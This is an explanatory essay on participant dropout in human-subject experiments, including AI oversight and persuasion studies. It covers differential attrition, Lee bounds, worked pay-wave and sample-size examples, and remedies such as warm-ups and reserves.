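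As with exclusions, only losses after assignment can bias the comparison between conditions, so researchers should count them separately from earlier ones. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) does this for its second study, which recruited 1,555 people. Of these, 144 failed checks, 60 left before assignment and 135 left afterwards.

It also helps to know which page people were on when they quit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. The researchers grouped dropouts by the last page they had submitted, counting from the last page that all the groups shared. Because this method counts someone who quits while reading a page under the previous page, the researchers separately checked how many people had quit with the warning on screen. Only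 five of the 1,025 people who saw it had done so.

### Why live sessions suffer most

If a judge who was due to read a finished transcript doesn't show up, the study loses one verdict. But a live debate between two people in front of a human judge can't go ahead unless all three show up. If each person shows up with probability *s*, independently of the others, a group of *n* is complete with probability *s*ⁿ. With 85% attendance, that is 72% for a pair, 61% for three people and 52% for four.

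Suppose researchers schedule 100 three-person debates. About 255 of the 300 people will turn up, but only about 61 debates will have all three people and can go ahead. Some 70 people will have arrived on time but be unable to take part, and the researchers will still have to pay them.

Someone who leaves midway does the same damage. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in pairs, and five of them ran out of time on a decision. Each timeout also ended the game for the other player, so the study lost ten complete records. An absence can be less disruptive in a discussion group. The groups in the study by Carro and colleagues had two to four members and a coordinator, so one absence changed the size of the group but did not have to end the session.

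The loss is harder to deal with when only one condition has to meet live. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) paired 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap to write a plan with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Half the pairs had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The other half could work however they liked. Of the 194 people in the structured condition, 77 could not meet their partner live, and that condition produced far fewer documents.

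Farach and colleagues treated failure to produce a document as an outcome in its own right. Oversight researchers could treat dropout the same way, because a format that many judges abandon would be a poor choice for an employer even if the judges who finish are accurate.

Human partners may also increase dropout. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI persuaders with human ones in four studies. Between 3.5% and 5% of people in each study left after treatment began. In two of the four, dropout was lower with an AI persuader than with a human one.

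### The freelancer experiment

Even a small loss per session adds up. If judges have a 98% chance of returning after each session, 83% will complete ten sessions. Khan and colleagues needed their contractors for four weeks of judging, and Recchia and colleagues' second experiment also took several weeks.

In that experiment, UK freelancers who had completed a trial task checked GPT-4's answers to 48 specialist questions by researching them online, and recorded their screens. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. They estimated how likely each option was to be right before seeing the model's answer, after reading it and again after the research. Half of them also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. For a Lojban translation, these covered the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

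The researchers calculated that 106 people would give a 90% chance of detecting a gain of four correct answers out of 48. They planned waves of 70 and 36 people, then enlarged the second to 39 to replace the three who did not finish the first wave.

At least one freelancer passed the work to someone else, a hidden form of attrition because the record still looked complete. The substitute may not have done the trial task, and a screen recording shows the work but not who is doing it.

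#### What changed between the waves

The researchers were unhappy with the instructions and incentives in the first wave, so they changed both for the second. People in the first wave could earn $100 on top of their basic pay by summarising their reasoning. In the second wave, the summary was compulsory, and people got $20 on top of their basic pay for reading the guidelines and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Someone who was right 75% of the time would earn more than $500 from these bonuses.

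First-wave participants who reached a conclusion early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking the AI's claims. Second-wave participants could stop early or continue past 20 minutes. The two waves also got different advice on whether to start the timer before or after reading the question and guidelines. Starting it before would have taken more research time from the group with research questions, since it had more to read.

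| | Finishers | Accuracy with research questions | Accuracy without them | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 67 | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave | 39 | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Both waves | 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

The research questions appeared harmful in the first wave and made no significant difference in the second. The pooled result is roughly an average of the two, weighted by the number of people in each:

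(67 × −2 + 39 × 1) ÷ 106 ≈ −0.9 points

This figure doesn't describe either wave well, and it depends on how many people happened to work under each set of instructions. If the wave sizes had been reversed, the pooled difference would have been about −0.1 points.

Each wave is a fair experiment on its own, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups within it. The comparison between waves is much weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to waves. Pay and instructions also changed together, so nobody can tell which change mattered, if either did. The effect may not have changed at all. For participants' final confidence in the right answer, the published averages and spreads imply that if the effect were the same in both waves, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

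The pooled result also depends on the analysis. A preregistered secondary analysis, which used each person's estimates for every question, found that people with research questions improved slightly less than the others (*p* = 0.010). This result also came from the first wave, and the second showed no sign of it. The research questions didn't help overall and may have done some harm under the first wave's conditions.

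Dropout is unlikely to explain the first-wave result. Even if all three missing people had belonged to the group with research questions and would each have scored 85%, including them would have raised that group's average from 72% to about 73%, closing only about half of the gap.

A better explanation is that many of the research questions were poor. Recchia and colleagues asked experts about the lists of research questions for items the model had answered wrongly. The experts thought only 39% of the research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. After checking one wrong answer, a participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The research questions made people slightly more sceptical of right answers but no more sceptical of wrong ones.

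### When the conditions lose different people

*Differential attrition* is attrition that differs between conditions in amount or in the kind of person lost. The best-known demonstration is in Zhou and Fishbach's *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (2016). They asked people online to write about their feelings on either eyeliner or aftershave. Collins recounts in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less than those who finished the aftershave task.

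The writing task had not changed anyone's weight. Many people quit once they saw the topic, and women made up 43% of those who stayed in the eyeliner group and 30% in the aftershave group. If men weigh about 30 pounds more than women on average, that imbalance explains only about four pounds of the 23-pound difference. The people who stayed must have differed in other ways too, or chance played a large part.

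In another experiment, Zhou and Fishbach got a false result that was easier to believe. They asked 198 people for their views on gun control, had half of them write an explanation, and then asked again. In the writing group, 36% dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody left the other group. This made writing seem to increase support for gun control.

Oversight experiments can have the same problem. Carro and colleagues' judges had to write questions to the adviser in consultancy but only had to read in debate. If people who dislike typing drop out of consultancy, and they are also less careful judges, consultancy will look better than it is.

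#### Recent studies of people and AI

The same problem appears in current experiments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared a debunking conversation with an AI, an unrelated AI conversation and a list of information. *Just the Facts* (2026) also used AI to challenge conspiracy beliefs. Eight of the 26 dropouts in its second study left after a failed connection kept them from getting any message from the AI, so they were not reacting to what it said. The table leaves out people whose connection failed.

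| Study | Conditions | Dropout | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* | Debunking chat, unrelated chat, information list | 32, 3 and 0 people, out of 766 | Under 0.001 |
| *Just the Facts*, second study | Main AI treatment, single AI message, control | 3.7%, 0.8%, 1.0% | 0.011 |
| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, second study | No warning, general warning, specific warning | 7.9%, 10.3%, 11.6% | 0.064 for the specific warning |
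| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | No disclosure, two kinds of disclosure | 6.3%, 8.2%, 8.1% | 0.39 |

A non-significant test for differential attrition is only weak evidence that dropout was similar across groups. With 500 people in each of two groups, a study has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 8% dropout. *The AI's Poker Face* treats a *p*-value of 0.064 as no evidence of differential attrition, although it lost more than a fifth of its participants after the first check. Calculating how much the missing participants could have changed the result is more useful.

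Researchers' exclusion rules can also cause uneven losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then three more that everyone solved alone. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12. People with the assistant could reach that minimum by asking it for answers. The rules removed six of the 191 people with the assistant and 43 of the 163 without it.

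The remaining participants solved 57% of the final problems if they had used the assistant and 74% if they had not. Much of this gap may come from the exclusions. If the excluded participants would have solved 20% of the final problems, the gap for the full groups would be about four points instead of 17.

Liu, Christian and colleagues recognised the problem and reran the experiment with a short test before anyone had the assistant. This time they excluded 11.7% of one group and 12.9% of the other, and the gap fell to six points. They had also changed what people without the assistant saw on screen, so the fairer exclusions may not explain the whole reduction.

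### People who refuse to work without AI

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes a study in which much of the loss happened before assignment. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced software developers take 19% longer on their tasks. A second began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each.

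By then, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first experiment also describes withholding tasks.

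In the second experiment, METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these estimates are too low because the missing developers and tasks are probably those that AI helps most.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but the comparison does not cover the tasks they held back. Unfinished tasks could also have biased the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, working without it will look faster than it is.

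The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to gauge the size of the problem. The public data gave an overall saving of 6%. This rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled the cases in which AI had helped most. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large saving, so the 20% illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a corrected estimate.

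An oversight experiment with an unaided condition could meet the same refusals, especially if it recruits professionals who use AI every day. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't hold back. In most oversight studies, researchers already choose the questions, so judges can only decline to take part or quit. Another option is to give each person AI for every task or for none. That would stop people from selecting tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection in which developers take part.

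### Putting bounds on the damage

Researchers can calculate how much the missing people could have changed the results, even without knowing what those people would have done. The economist David Lee published a common method for this in 2009, and Farach and colleagues used it for their missing documents.

Suppose a study assigns 100 judges to use an AI tool and 100 to work without it. With the tool, 80 finish and 60 of them are right. Without it, 90 finish and 63 are right. The accuracies are

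with the tool: 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

without the tool: 63 ÷ 90 = 70%

The tool seems to add five points, but it also seems to have made some people drop out. Lee's method assumes *monotonicity*, which means that the tool affects dropout in one direction only. In this case, the assumption is that the tool may have made some people leave who would otherwise have finished, but made no one stay who would otherwise have left.

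If it holds, the 90 finishers without the tool include about ten people who would have left if they had been given it. Removing those ten would leave two comparable groups of 80. Nobody knows which ten they are, so the method tries both extremes:

- If all ten were right, the other 80 include 53 correct judges, or 66.25%. The gain from the tool is 75 − 66.25 = 8.75 points.
- If all ten were wrong, the other 80 include 63 correct judges, or 78.75%. The gain is 75 − 78.75 = −3.75 points.

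The true effect therefore lies between −3.75 and +8.75 points, before allowing for sampling error, so the study can't show whether the tool helps or harms. The range applies only to people who would finish in either condition and excludes judges who drop out because of the tool.

Reducing the difference in dropout narrows the range quickly. If 88 people had finished with the tool and 66 of them had been right, accuracy would still be 75% with the tool and 70% without it, but the method would remove only two people, and the bounds would be about 3.4 and 5.7 points.

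Monotonicity could easily fail. A tool might bore some judges into leaving and entertain others into staying. If these effects cancelled out, both conditions would lose the same number of people and the method would make no correction, even though different kinds of judge had stayed in each. Without assuming monotonicity, researchers have to consider every possible verdict from the 30 missing people. In the first example, the gain for everyone assigned could be anywhere from −13 to +17 points.

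Researchers can also fill in the missing answers. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* assumed that the people who left had not changed their minds, and used their answers from before the conversation. A debate study that collects an initial verdict could do the same. If half of the missing judges in the first example had started with the right answer, the gain would fall from five points to two. This method assumes the tool would have had no effect on the people who left, which is cautious if it would have helped them but too generous if it would have misled them. The conspiracy study also calculated Lee's bounds, which excluded zero for every effect that had been significant.

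### How many people to invite

Researchers can plan for losses by multiplying the expected rates at each stage. Suppose a two-session study needs 200 usable judges. It expects 85% of people who accept to show up, 80% of those to return for the second session and 92% of those to pass the checks. The number who must accept is

200 ÷ (0.85 × 0.80 × 0.92) ≈ 320

Of the 320, about 272 will attend the first session, 218 will return and 200 will pass.

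This plan produces 200 judges on average, so it will fall short nearly half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching 200, about 345 people must accept, assuming the rates are right. If only 75% show up, about 362 must accept just to get 200 on average, so a small pilot to measure attendance is worth the money. In *The AI's Poker Face*, 82% of people opened the survey, which suggests that 85% is a reasonable guess for a short online study, but attendance at a live appointment may be lower.

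Inviting extra people can make up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't correct the imbalance that uneven dropout causes. If a tool makes impatient judges quit, inviting twice as many people will produce a larger sample in which impatient judges are still underrepresented.

### Keeping and replacing people

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about specific times before enrolment | No-shows and people who can't return | Favours people with free time |
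| A warm-up before assignment | Equipment problems and people who dislike the task | Costs money and may give judges practice |
| Reminders | People who forget | Does little for people who dislike the task |
| Paid reserves | Live sessions that one absence would cancel | Some people earn money for waiting |
| Random replacement | Too few finishers | Does not bring back the kind of people who left |

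The warm-up is the best protection for a comparison between formats because it moves dropout to before assignment. It should include the most demanding part of every condition, such as typing questions to an adviser or speaking into a microphone, so that people who won't do it can leave before they are assigned a condition. The remaining sample represents only people willing to do the task, but this is usually a smaller problem than a biased comparison. Collins reports that Zhou and Fishbach halved attrition by telling people how important it was not to quit midway and having them copy out the sentence "I will answer open-ended questions."

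Reserves are most useful for live sessions. With 85% attendance, inviting four people to a three-person debate raises the chance of having enough from 61% to 89%, and inviting five raises it to 97%. Reserves should come from the same pool and pass the same tests as everyone else. Researchers should randomly assign the format and roles only after people arrive, so that absences can't depend on either.

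Pay can also affect who stays. Carro and colleagues adjusted pay partly to encourage people to arrive on time for group sessions. Any attendance bonus should be the same in every condition. When people want to stop, researchers can offer them a small payment for one last verdict, so that some dropouts still provide usable data.

Researchers should keep anyone who leaves after assignment in the published count for their original condition. The replacement should take the next place on a random list drawn up before the study, whichever condition that is. Filling the vacant place directly hides differences in dropout between conditions. In the earlier example, researchers could keep adding people to the tool condition until 90 had finished. The two groups would then be equal in size, and a reader who saw only the final numbers would think the tool had no effect on dropout.

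Replacements should also do the same experiment as the people they replace. Recchia and colleagues moved three places to their second wave, which had different pay and instructions. Three people made little difference, but a study that loses a third of its judges could end up with most of its replacements working under new rules. Researchers who need to change the rules partway through should treat the rest as a separate experiment and set its sample size in advance.
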